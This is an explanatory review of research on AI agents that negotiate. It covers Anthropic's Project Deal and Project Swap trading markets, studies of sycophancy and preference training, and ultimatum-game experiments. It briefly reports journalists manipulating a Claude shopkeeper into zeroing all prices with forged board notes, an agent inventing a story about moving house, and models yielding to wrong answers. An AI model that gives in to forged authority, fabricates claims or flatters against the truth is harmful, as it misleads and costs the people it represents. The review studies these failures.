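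*Game-theoretic LLM* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested a more direct remedy with older models. Two agents, each with private values for the items, divided books, hats and balls. The researchers chose 44 difficult cases, in which the two sides wanted much the same things, and gave both agents a procedure to follow. Each agent listed what the other might value, proposed the division that was best for itself among those the other could consider fair, and revised its beliefs after a rejection. The best possible average for the pair was 12.48 points.

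| Model | Rounds, without and with procedure | Deals closed, without and with procedure | Joint points, without and with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18.5, 4.9 | 64%, 100% | 7.14, 12.18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4.4, 4.1 | 48%, 100% | 5.70, 12.31 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.1, 4.5 | 95%, 100% | 11.11, 12.11 |

The procedure raised joint value while shortening the negotiations, which counts against the idea that agents simply need more time. But most of the improvement came from closing more deals. Assuming failed negotiations scored zero, GPT-4o's completed deals averaged about 11.2 points without the procedure, and closing every case at that value would have produced about four-fifths of the procedure's gain. Better contracts account for the rest. The procedure also assumes that the other side behaves rationally, and Hua and colleagues warn that a deceptive opponent could exploit it.

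The best evidence that continuing to negotiate after a deal can help both sides comes from human negotiators. In 1985, the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed that after two sides agreed, a neutral third party should look for a deal that both preferred. If either side rejected it, the original would stand. Early attempts with software had limited success. Yang and Nyarko describe a study of 163 pairs with inefficient agreements. Of these, 52 entered this extra stage and only 21 improved their deal. The participants had to reopen the negotiation with each other, and many exchanged few messages.

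Yang and Nyarko had a language model do the searching instead. Pairs of people negotiated the sale of a web domain. After they agreed, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately, then proposed a revised contract. Both sides accepted it in 65 of 75 pairs. All but two of the proposals kept the same price, so the changes did not simply shift money from one side to the other. Only 12 of the 75 original agreements contained any terms besides the price, and the model mostly added missing ones, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the technical transfer.

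People who went through this process rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for pairs who kept their original deal. The comparison group had no interview, so the extra attention may explain some of the difference. The researchers also didn't calculate what the new terms were worth. Still, most participants chose the new terms when both sides could have kept their original deal.

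The order of events may help explain why. A buyer who mentions an urgent deadline while the price is still open gives the seller a reason to hold out for more. Once they have agreed on a price, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, and may learn that the seller wants a quick sale too.

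## What happened when agents traded for real people?

Most of these experiments use invented principals with invented limits. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has twice had agents trade real belongings on behalf of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for second-hand goods that ran in December 2025, and its *Project Swap* (2026) describes a later book exchange. Of the evidence so far, these two trials come closest to real use.

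### A second-hand market run by agents

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco volunteered for Project Deal. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers became the agent's instructions. Everyone had a budget of $100, which Anthropic paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what the agent had bought and sold.

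The agents traded in a channel on the company's Slack. The software picked agents at random, and each could then list an item, bid for someone else's or close a deal, all in ordinary language. Nobody approved the deals, and the agents could not consult the people they traded for. Anthropic says it would not recommend this arrangement outside an experiment.

Four copies of the market ran at the same time. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's frontier model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People would hand over goods in only one of the four, an all-Opus market, and they did not learn which one until they had completed a survey. The same people took part in every market with the same belongings and instructions, so Anthropic could compare the two models fairly directly.

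In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The table shows how much using Opus instead of Haiku changed the results. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two models performed equally well.

| Outcome | Difference with Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
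| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |

The price estimates compare sales of the same item in different markets, so they depend mainly on the 161 items that sold at least twice. The average price was about $20, so each difference is 12% or 13% of a typical sale. The estimates are rough, and the p-value for sellers implies that the true advantage could be anywhere from about 30 cents to $5.

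Haiku did worse in both roles, whereas several models in the simulations were weak only as buyers or only as sellers. Its worse results don't necessarily mean that it conceded more. An Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to $35. Of the $30 difference, $20 came from Haiku's lower asking price, $5 from its concession, and $5 from the bidding between Opus's buyers. Anthropic warns that Opus agents may have found better trading opportunities, in which case the figures overstate how much better they bargained.

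Before adjustment, Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap of $5.55. The $2.45 estimate is a better guide to what a Haiku buyer lost, because the two groups of buyers did not buy the same items.

### The folding bicycle

One participant, Rowan, wanted a bike and had asked for an agent that talked like a cowboy down on his luck. In an all-Opus market, Rowan's agent advertised for any kind of bike and said it could spend up to $100. The agent for another employee, Celine, offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed repairs. It suggested about $75 and said it was open to discussion. Rowan's agent mentioned the bike's faults and proposed to "meet in the middle at $55". Celine's agent proposed splitting the difference at $65, and Rowan's agent accepted.

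The final price is halfway between the two offers, and each side moved by $10. Rowan's agent proposed $55 without having made an earlier bid, but $55 would have been the midpoint only if the agent had first offered $35. If it had opened at $35 and Celine's agent had still split the difference, Rowan would have paid $55. Opening with a compromise may therefore have cost Rowan $10.

Both agents also did things that negotiation textbooks warn against. The buyer revealed its budget before anyone had named a price. Celine's agent, the seller, did not take advantage of this. It asked for $25 less than that budget and signalled in the same message that it would lower its price.

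None of this shows which agent was soft, because neither side's limit appears in the conversation. If Celine would have accepted $30 and Rowan would have paid up to $70, a price of $65 gave Celine $35 of the $40 surplus. If the limits were $60 and $100, the same price gave Rowan $35 of the $40. The advertised $100 doesn't establish Rowan's limit, since Rowan might have paid that much for a good bike but not for a broken one.

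In one of the mixed markets, a Haiku agent acting for Celine sold the same bike to Rowan for $38 instead of $65. If the agents respected their principals' limits in both markets, Celine would have accepted $38 and Rowan would have paid $65, so the bargaining zone was at least $27 wide. The people, the bike and the interviews were the same, but the price varied with the agents and how the conversation happened to go.

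Celine was willing to sell the bike for $38 and Rowan was willing to pay $65, so the $38 price was at least $27 below Rowan's limit and the $65 price was at least $27 above Celine's. The friendly split between the two Opus agents may therefore have been good for Celine and poor for Rowan. However, Anthropic chose the bike as an illustration, and the price difference is unusually large. Among the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average.

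In another deal in the real market, a buyer's agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls and explained that its principal had let it spend up to $5 on a present for itself. The seller's agent accepted at once and wrote that a sale to "a fellow Claude" felt "cosmically correct". The seller's agent could have asked for another dollar without losing much if the buyer refused. The loss is trivial at these prices, but the exchange raises the possibility that agents bargain less hard when they recognise the other agent as the same model.

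### Telling an agent to be aggressive

One participant asked their agent to be friendly because the other side would be coworkers, and did not want to seem like "a haggler". Another told their agent to negotiate hard and start with very low bids. Anthropic had Claude read all the interviews and identify the people who had asked for aggressive bargaining, then checked whether they got better deals.

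Sellers who gave their agents aggressive instructions received about $6 more per item sold, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. To allow for this, Anthropic measured how much of the range between a seller's asking price and minimum price the agent obtained. A seller who asks $60, would take $40 and gets $50 has obtained half of that range. By this measure, the advantage shrank to about $1, which could easily be due to chance. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold. Buyers who gave such instructions paid 56 cents more on average, which could also be due to chance.

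Adjusting for asking prices may remove part of the effect of hard bargaining, because asking for more is one of the main things a hard bargainer does. In several of the simulations, a higher opening price led to a higher final price. But the aggressive sellers may have asked for more because they owned more valuable things. Participants chose their own instructions, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

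The result for buyers is also too imprecise to show that aggressive instructions are useless. The reported p-value implies a range from a saving of about $3.30 to an extra cost of about $4.50. That range includes the $2.45 that buyers saved by having Opus, so the instructions could have helped as much as the better model did. Anthropic acknowledges that its finding is in some tension with 2025 work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies affect how well their agents perform.

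According to Anthropic, the weak effect doesn't seem to be due to agents failing to follow instructions, because they could follow unusual requests very closely. Rowan's agent, for example, stayed in character throughout, although adopting a voice is easier than changing when to concede.

### A market for books

In Project Swap, employees at six Anthropic offices each brought a book to give away. Each employee chatted for about five minutes about their reading tastes, then sent a Claude agent onto an open trading floor to pitch the book, haggle and make deals with other people's agents. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

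Participants also ranked ten books themselves, so that Anthropic could check how well the agents understood their preferences. Across the 45 possible pairs of books, the agents agreed with their principals about which book was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but the agents were still wrong about nearly two pairs in five.

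The agents traded well given what they knew. The market fell short of its potential mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented. Suppose the best available book would be worth 10 points to a reader. The agent wrongly believes the reader would prefer another book, which is really worth 6, and after bargaining, ends up with one worth 5. Better bargaining would have gained the reader 1 point, while a better understanding of the reader's tastes would have gained 4.

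Simulations usually leave out this kind of loss, because the researchers give every agent its exact limit or a table of points. An agent in real use has to work out from a few remarks what its principal wants and how much. One of the agents in Project Deal bought its principal a snowboard identical to one he already owned, and bargaining harder over the price would not have made that a good purchase. An agent that is unsure what its principal wants can also look soft, because it may give up something important without knowing that it matters.

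Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. This is better evidence than the comparison in Project Deal, because here the researchers themselves changed the instructions. The result still depends on which models and instructions they tried, since a large difference in ability between two models will matter more than a slight difference between two prompts.

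Swapping books is also an easier test than bargaining over money, because two readers who each prefer the other's book can both gain without either making a concession.

### Colleagues, small sums and one company's models

The participants in both markets worked for the same company, and those in Project Deal had volunteered. Coworkers have reasons to be generous to each other that strangers don't, so a low price in this market is weaker evidence of soft bargaining than it would be elsewhere. The sums were also small, with a median item price of $12, and participants were spending money that Anthropic had given them.

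Anthropic says it did not make the Project Deal market especially competitive or adversarial. Claude has done much worse when people tried to exploit it. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), employees goaded an earlier Claude shopkeeper into selling tungsten cubes and other products at a substantial loss. When the experiment moved to *The Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, nearly 70 journalists had access to the shopkeeper. They twice persuaded it to cut every price to zero, once by appealing to its "communist roots" and once with forged notes from a board meeting, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). It ended more than $1,000 in the red. Those shopkeepers faced people who enjoyed tricking them, while the agents in Project Deal faced other agents that were trying to make a purchase, so the good results there are little evidence of how Claude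 would handle a hostile counterpart.

Every agent in Project Deal was a Claude model. Two copies of a model that tends to split the difference will agree easily, but an agent from another company might hold out for a better price. No one traded without an agent, so we don't know whether Celine and Rowan would have settled on $65, $38 or another price on their own.

Anthropic also designed, ran and reported the experiments on its own products. The finding that a more capable model gets better deals is convenient for a company that sells access to models. But Anthropic published p-values for its main comparisons and reported several embarrassing details, including an agent that invented a story about moving house. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), published four months after Project Deal, still describes "a lot of uncertainty" about how agents will interact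 at scale.

### Why principals may not notice

People in Project Deal who were represented by the weaker model, Haiku, got worse prices than people represented by Opus, but reported similar fairness and satisfaction. Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents averaged 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus on a seven-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

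The fairness ratings may be a poor test. If the ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, an Opus agent that did well in both roles would produce some ratings below 4 and others above it, and these would cancel out in the average.

The survey also asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in the four markets. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. With so few people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had chosen Opus, so the survey could have missed a moderate preference. Participants were also judging everything they had bought and sold, and getting a bike they wanted probably mattered more to them than saving a few dollars on it.

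A participant represented by Haiku could easily have overlooked the loss. The average participant in the real market sold 2.7 items and bought 2.7. At the measured price differences, having Haiku as both buyer and seller would have cost that person about $14, spread over five or six trades. Each trade would have looked reasonable, because the other side had agreed to it and the price was within the limits the person had set.

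These participants saw the results of all four markets before answering, whereas an ordinary principal sees only one. Someone whose agent sells a bike for $38 can check that this is more than their minimum, but can't know that another agent would have got $65 from the same buyer. They might even be pleased with how smoothly the sale went. If an agent fails to make a deal, its principal at least has a reason to ask what went wrong.

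People who read the conversation might find that the agent had disclosed its budget or accepted the first offer, but few will have time to read it. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects that people will see only the outcome of most exchanges between agents. At Anthropic, reading everything that their Claude agents produce would already take even non-technical employees half their working week, according to Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*.

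## Does training for helpfulness cause soft bargaining?

The leading models in these experiments are assistants trained to be helpful and pleasant to talk to. Several research groups suspect that this training makes them concede too early. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), whose Microsoft project trains small models to negotiate, argue in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* that openness and eagerness to agree suit a cooperative conversation but lead models to disclose information too early and accommodate too much when the other side wants something different. Bergemann and colleagues, most of them at Yale, blame "pre-training objectives" that reward fluency and agreeableness. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), at Oxford, are more cautious in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, calling the same idea a "candidate" explanation for premature concession.

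All three groups assert that training for helpfulness causes soft bargaining, but none of them tests it. The Microsoft team makes the claim in its introduction, then trains a model further in its experiments. If a soft model learns to bargain harder, training can remove softness, but that doesn't show what caused it. Bergemann and colleagues offer helpfulness training as the common cause of failures that other researchers had reported, but their tournament compares finished models. Albayaydh and Zhao raise the idea while reviewing earlier work, but their trials vary the negotiation protocol and the model.

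*Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) studies ultimatum games, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts or refuses. It attributes GPT-4o's behaviour to RLHF because rewording the instructions barely changed that behaviour. The wording is therefore unlikely to be the cause, but a model without RLHF might behave just as consistently.

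The hypothesis depends on three claims, each with less evidence than the one before: preference training rewards agreeable answers, models trained this way become agreeable toward negotiating counterparts as well as users, and this agreeableness, rather than weak strategy, causes their concessions.

### What preference training rewards

Preference training teaches a model to produce the kind of answer that people or another model prefer when they compare pairs. The classic evidence that this encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth, comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises it, human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences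 sometimes made it less truthful.

A formula given by Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, shows how a mild preference can become a strong habit. In its idealised form, preference training reweights what the model would have said anyway:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/β)

Here *r* is the reward for an answer, and β sets how closely the model must stay to its starting point. Suppose a model accepts an offer 40% of the time before training. If the reward for accepting is one point higher than for refusing and β is 1, acceptance rises to 64%. If β is 0.5, it rises to 83%. If raters instead favor refusing by one point, acceptance falls to 20% when β is 1. The effect on bargaining therefore depends on which answers the raters saw and which they preferred.

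Sycophancy persists. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. *The Silicon Mirror* (2026) tested models in 437 scenarios designed to provoke sycophancy and found it in 46.0% of cases for a Gemini model and 9.6% for a Claude model. It suggests that RLHF made the Gemini family more sycophantic than the Claude family, but finished models also differ in many other ways.

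Preference training can clearly reward agreement with the user's opinions. It may not reward concessions to a seller, because the user pays for them, and a rater who saw the final bill might well prefer the firmer answer.

### From the user to the counterpart

An agent that served only its user would refuse to overpay, since the user asked for a low price. Helpfulness can cause soft bargaining only if the agent treats the seller partly as if the seller were the user. This could happen because chat models read a conversation as a series of messages labeled by sender. If the software labels the seller's messages as the user's, the model may respond with habits it learned for users.

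*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) looked for sycophancy between agents in debates, where models sometimes dropped a correct answer after reading the others' reasoning. Telling the agents that correct answers would earn a payoff did not make them do this less often. The agents did yield to each other, but they had all already been trained as assistants, so the debates can't show that helpfulness training is the reason.

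Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, tested the cause more directly. They chose humanities questions that a model answered correctly and with high confidence, then showed it three other models' arguments for the same wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched to the wrong answer 76% of the time. The researchers then compared assistants from four families (Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen) with the pretrained models they came from, under three kinds of pressure. The pretrained models yielded at least as often as the assistants in 10 of the 12 comparisons. In one comparison, Qwen's rate was 92.0% before assistant training and 37.9% after.

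The effect of the labels also did not fit the hypothesis, which suggests that Llama should yield most often to arguments labeled as the user's. It yielded 76% of the time when the arguments carried that label, but 98% when they appeared as its own earlier messages or as the output of a software tool.

A negotiation differs from this test in two ways. First, the three models agreed unanimously, and when one of four took the other side, Llama yielded less than 13% of the time under the user's label. A buyer facing a single seller is under no group pressure. Second, assistant training also rewards correct answers, which may help a model resist a false claim, but a used bicycle has no correct price. The results show that a model can yield to other agents without any helpfulness training, but such training might still make it yield more in bargaining.

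In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how models treat other players when money is at stake. They tested seven families of open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, in three versions: one with only pretraining, one also trained on example answers, and one trained further on preferences or other rewards. Copies of each version played each other for 200 rounds. In one game, each of three players could pay to benefit the other two. At the most generous setting, paying $1 gave each of the others $1.20.

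Assistant training does not appear to make models accommodating towards everyone. When they could see the last forty rounds, the pretrained models paid 54% of the time, those that had learned from examples 16%, and the final versions 12%. The later versions also cooperated less on average in each of the other five games with a simple choice of whether to cooperate.

However, the pretrained models may have been choosing almost at random rather than being generous, since they paid just as often when $1 gave each of the others only 55 cents. Players in these games also don't make offers or hold out for better ones, and in some model families the last stage of training was not aimed at helpfulness. Even so, the results count against the idea that assistant training makes a model give way to whoever it deals with.

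Another result from the same experiment suggests why single questions could give a different impression. In a game where players contribute to a shared pool, the final versions contributed 8.6 percentage points more often than the example-trained ones in a single isolated decision, but 0.8 points less often over repeated rounds. The repeated-round difference varied widely between model families, but any generosity that the last stage added did not reliably carry over to repeated play with others.

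Giving a model a role can also weaken its usual deference. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters with different personalities. In 9 of 13 models, more agreeable characters were more sycophantic, but most models were less sycophantic when playing a character than when answering as themselves. Researchers usually give negotiating agents a role too. For example, Bergemann and colleagues' instructions begin by calling the agent a skilled bargainer.

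### Agreeable agents and weak strategists

An agreeable disposition can produce concessions if an experimenter makes it strong enough. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents told to be highly agreeable while negotiating over a refund had given up more than 40% of it by the last turns, while disagreeable ones stayed below 10% for most of the conversation. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) found that GPT-4 scored lower in disputes when given a more agreeable personality, as both buyer and seller. Personality did not predict the score among people in the same kind of dispute.

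The comparison with humans suggests that models exaggerate the traits they are told to play. In both studies, the agreeableness came from the instructions, so neither shows that an assistant without them behaves like the agreeable character.

A negotiator's tone can also change without a significant change in price. *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025) altered a model's internal activity while it negotiated, to make its language more accommodating. Buyers changed how often they apologised, expressed thanks and made indirect requests, but neither the price nor the rate of agreement changed significantly. The study could have missed a modest effect on price, but a conciliatory tone is poor evidence that an agent is accepting a worse price.

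The main alternative explanation is that agents bargain badly because they don't plan. In the car negotiations run by Cosentino and colleagues, agents worked out what the other side wanted but rarely used it to get something in return. A tendency to please could cause this, but so could answering each message without thinking ahead.

Zhang and colleagues' simulated negotiations better separate the two explanations. Claude Opus 4.7's shortfall disappeared when the model was given the counterpart's limit, urgency and stance. If a tendency to be nice had caused the concessions, providing the seller's limit should not have eliminated the shortfall.

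Social influence may also have played a role in the same experiments. All thirteen models did slightly worse when the counterpart's messages revealed its mood, and the researchers attribute this partly to friendly messages.

Weaker models also make mistakes that agreeableness can't explain. GPT-4o-mini missed many feasible deals, and Qwen2.5-7B often haggled until it ran out of rounds. An agent too inclined to agree should have made these mistakes less often.

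### Learning to compromise from people

Negotiating programs gave in too easily before anyone trained chat assistants to be helpful. For *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a team mostly at Facebook collected 5,808 conversations in which pairs of people divided books, hats and balls. Each person had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points. The researchers trained a small neural network to imitate the conversations and found it "overly willing to compromise".

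They then tried two remedies. One was reinforcement learning, in which the network negotiated against a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from its own score. The other was look-ahead, in which the program drafted ten candidate messages at each turn, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the candidate with the best average result. The table shows how the agents did against people.

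| Agent | Deals closed | Points per deal | Points overall, counting failures as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Imitation with look-ahead | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Reinforcement learning with look-ahead | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 |

The imitator's conversations with people lasted 5.3 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for the agent that had both remedies. But the firmer agent lost so many deals that it earned slightly less overall. People often walked away with nothing rather than give in to an agent that kept repeating the same demand. Adding look-ahead to the imitator, without changing its training, gave the best result. This supports poor planning as a cause of softness, since the same network earned more once it chose messages based on where they would lead.

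Conversations between two people lasted 6.6 turns, so the imitator settled sooner than the people it had learned from. Copying human compromise therefore does not fully explain its behaviour either. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing likely text favours agreement, because there are only a few ways to say yes but many ways to make a counteroffer.

Suppose people accept a certain offer 40% of the time and otherwise make one of twenty counteroffers, each with a 3% chance. A program that always picks the most likely reply will accept every time, even though people usually refuse. Lewis and colleagues' imitator favored likely words less strongly, squaring the probability of each possible word and rescaling before it chose. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of whole replies in this example would raise acceptance from 40% to about 90%.

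A 2017 result shows that an agent can settle too readily without any training to please a user. We can't infer from it how much of modern models' softness comes from imitation, because they are much larger and learn from far more than negotiations. Imitation can also make an agent firmer if the examples are firm, as Bergemann and colleagues found when they trained two modern models.

### When the reward pays for closing

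Bergemann and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, open models with about 8 and 14 billion parameters. They had DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with itself, then trained the Qwen models to reproduce a filtered set of its moves. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1. Each model tried the same negotiation eight times, and the training reinforced its moves from the attempts that scored above the group's average. The researchers tested the models at every stage against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training.

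The examples made the models hold out for more. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share of the surplus rose from 22.4% to 40.8% as a buyer and from 32.5% to 60.6% as a seller. The models usually closed fewer deals, and the 14B seller's rate fell most sharply, from 97.3% of feasible deals to 49.3%. Reinforcement learning then reversed both changes. The 14B seller closed 99.0% of deals but took only 40.2% of the surplus, close to the 39.4% it took before any of this training. The 8B buyer's share fell back to 20.4%.

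Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which was worth up to 2.5 points:

reward = 0.5 × readable commands + 0.5 × commands that ran + 0.5 × consistent offers + surplus share

Walking away earned no reward for surplus share, while a deal could earn some. The researchers conclude that the models learned from the examples to hold out and from the reward to make deals.

This account fits the 14B seller well. After learning from the examples, the seller took at most about 68% of the surplus in the deals it closed. It closed fewer than half of its deals, so it captured no more than 34% of the available surplus, compared with about 40% after reinforcement learning. The reward pushed it towards closing because it had become too unwilling to concede, and its principal would have wanted the same correction.

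The 8B buyer is harder to explain. Unusually, the examples had raised both its share and its deal rate, which rose from 53.5% to 69.8% against GPT-4.1, so it captured about 28% of the available surplus. After reinforcement learning, it could have captured no more than 20.4% even if it had closed every deal. The part of the reward that measured surplus should therefore have favored the earlier, firmer version.

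The other parts of the reward may have outweighed it. An agent lost consistency points for accepting an offer worse than one it had rejected, or for proposing terms worse than ones the other side had turned down. An agent that agrees early has fewer chances to lose these points. Bergemann and colleagues did not train a model with a different reward, so their diagnosis is still a hypothesis.

The experiment nevertheless weakens the case against helpfulness, because automatic scoring of the models' commands and prices made them soft again without anyone rating their answers for pleasantness. The experiment doesn't show what preference training does, since the Qwen models were already assistants at the start. Reinforcement learning also doesn't have to make an agent soft. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) based its reward on economic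 results and trained a 30-billion-parameter agent that captured more than twice as much surplus as GPT-5.4.

### Why o3 is not soft

o3 is also an assistant, yet it was the toughest negotiator in the Yale tournament. It captured far more of the surplus in both roles than GPT-4.1, another assistant from the same company. If helpfulness training always made an agent soft, o3 should not have done so well.

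A weaker version of the hypothesis is still possible. Helpfulness training might soften every model somewhat, while o3's training in long reasoning more than makes up for it. If so, agreeableness alone can't explain which assistants bargain badly, because better strategy can overcome it.

Being helpful could even make an agent tougher. Bergemann and colleagues told every agent to open aggressively and pace its concessions, and an assistant that follows its principal's instructions closely will do that. Helpfulness covers both obeying the principal and pleasing whoever is speaking, and these habits conflict when the speaker is the other negotiator.

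Gemini 2.5 Flash is the tournament's best example of an accommodating agent, and the researchers warn against "helpful and agreeable" defaults because of its results as a buyer. But as a seller it did about as well as GPT-4.1. The same training produced both results, so a general tendency to accommodate is not enough to explain them.

### The comparison that is still missing

The decisive experiment would have the same model play the same bargaining game before and after preference training. No published study appears to have done this.

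Shapira and colleagues came closest to answering this question. They gave records of people playing several games to 120 pairs of open models, each pair consisting of a pretrained model and an assistant from the same developer. The games included an alternating-offers game, with 1,788 human decisions, and a price negotiation, with 1,182. At each decision, the researchers compared the probability the model assigned to accepting the offer with what the person had done.

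The pretrained model predicted people's behavior better than the assistants did in 75 of 79 valid comparisons for the alternating-offers game and 25 of 26 for the price negotiation. But in the first round, before there was any history, the assistants did better more often. They were also better at predicting one-off games, where their predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. Standard game theory predicts this outcome for self-interested players, and it isn't necessarily generous.

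These results concern prediction, and a model can predict that people will act in ways it would not act itself. Correlation also ignores the overall level of the predictions. If an assistant gave every offer a 20-point higher chance of acceptance than its paired pretrained model did, both could have the same correlation with human choices. Comparing the average probability of acceptance within each pair would be more informative about softness, though these probabilities would still be forecasts of someone else's decisions.

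A direct test is difficult in practice because pretrained models are bad at following instructions. When Shapira and colleagues removed the structured format from their prompts, the total probability that pretrained models gave to valid decisions fell from about 90% to below 10%. A pretrained model might therefore bargain badly just because it could not follow the game.

Researchers could avoid much of this problem by comparing a model trained only on example answers with the version that later went through preference training, since both can follow instructions. Developers have already released both versions of OLMo-3-7B and Tülu-3-8B, two of the families that Liu and colleagues used for their cooperation games. If the two versions played against the same scripted seller, and the preference-trained one accepted worse offers or raised its bids faster, that would be the first direct evidence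 that preference training makes a model bargain softly.

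## Does the negotiation setup cause soft bargaining?

Some of the softness in these experiments comes from how researchers set them up. One model offered the other player about 92% of $10 when it played for itself and about 20% when it advised a person, though its training was the same in both versions of the game. Smaller changes to a negotiation, such as its language or how it ends, can also make a model look softer or firmer.

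### Whose money is it?

The 92% comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to divide a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expects this should offer almost nothing. In experiments with people, proposers usually offer 40% to 50%.

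In the University of Chicago working paper *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) asked six models to propose splits of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the prompt described the responder as either a person or another AI. The table gives the average share offered and the estimated effect of each change, in percentage points.

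| Model | Average share offered | Stake ten times larger | Human responder, not AI | Advising a person, not playing for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | no clear change | +6.8 | −10.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −23.6 | no clear change |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | −4.8 | +27.2 | −12.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | no clear change | −71.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +6.6 | no clear change |
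| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | +12.9 | −5.3 |

Two models gave away more than half on average. Four moved closer to the self-interested benchmark as the stakes rose, and four were more generous to humans. Gemma moved further from the benchmark as the stakes rose and was less generous to humans.

The effect of each change depends on the others, which these averages don't show. According to the paper's most detailed regression, DeepSeek's offers fell as the stake rose only when it played for itself against another AI, from about 54% of $10 to 6% of $10,000. It offered a human about half at every stake. When it advised a person facing an AI, it suggested about 10% at every stake.

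The advising version is more relevant to a negotiating agent, because the money belongs to someone else. A chatbot has no use for $10, so giving most of it away may not be a mistake. Llama 3.3 70B was no longer extremely generous once a person stood to lose the money. The small Llama 3.2 was still generous, advising a person to offer another person about 85% of $10 and 40% of $10,000.

Araujo and Uhlig suspect that RLHF made some models too generous. But Llama 3.3 70B had the same training when it offered 92% and when it offered 20%, so training alone can't explain the difference.

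They also report that every model, as proposer, gave up a large share of what it could have earned. A proposer can lose earnings on this measure by offering too much or too little, because an offer the responder would probably refuse counts as earning nothing. DeepSeek's 10% offers count as a total loss because DeepSeek demanded more than 10% as a responder.

### Buyer or seller, first or second

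A model's role also matters in negotiations with several rounds. Zhang and colleagues had each of their thirteen models play both roles against the same kinds of simulated counterpart. Twelve got a larger share of the surplus as sellers, even though they closed slightly fewer deals in that role. Claude Opus 4.7's advantage as a seller was 11 percentage points when failed negotiations are counted as zero, or more than $4 of the $40 surplus in our example. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that did better as a buyer.

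The cause could be a habit learned from text in which sellers ask for a lot, or the simulator's price limits could have given sellers more room to open high. Either way, most of these models would look softer in a study that tested them only as buyers.

Which side opened the negotiation mattered less. The models' shares of the surplus differed from each other by about as much when the counterpart opened as when the models did. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract negotiations, the pairs captured 94.8% of the possible surplus before discounting when the buyer opened and 96.1% when the seller did. But in Oh and colleagues' camera sales, two older Gemini models paid less when they opened as buyers, so the effect may depend on the game or the model.

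### A clock, a turn limit and the cost of waiting

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. The software deducted time for each message as if someone were speaking it at 150 words a minute. The main tests used GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time.

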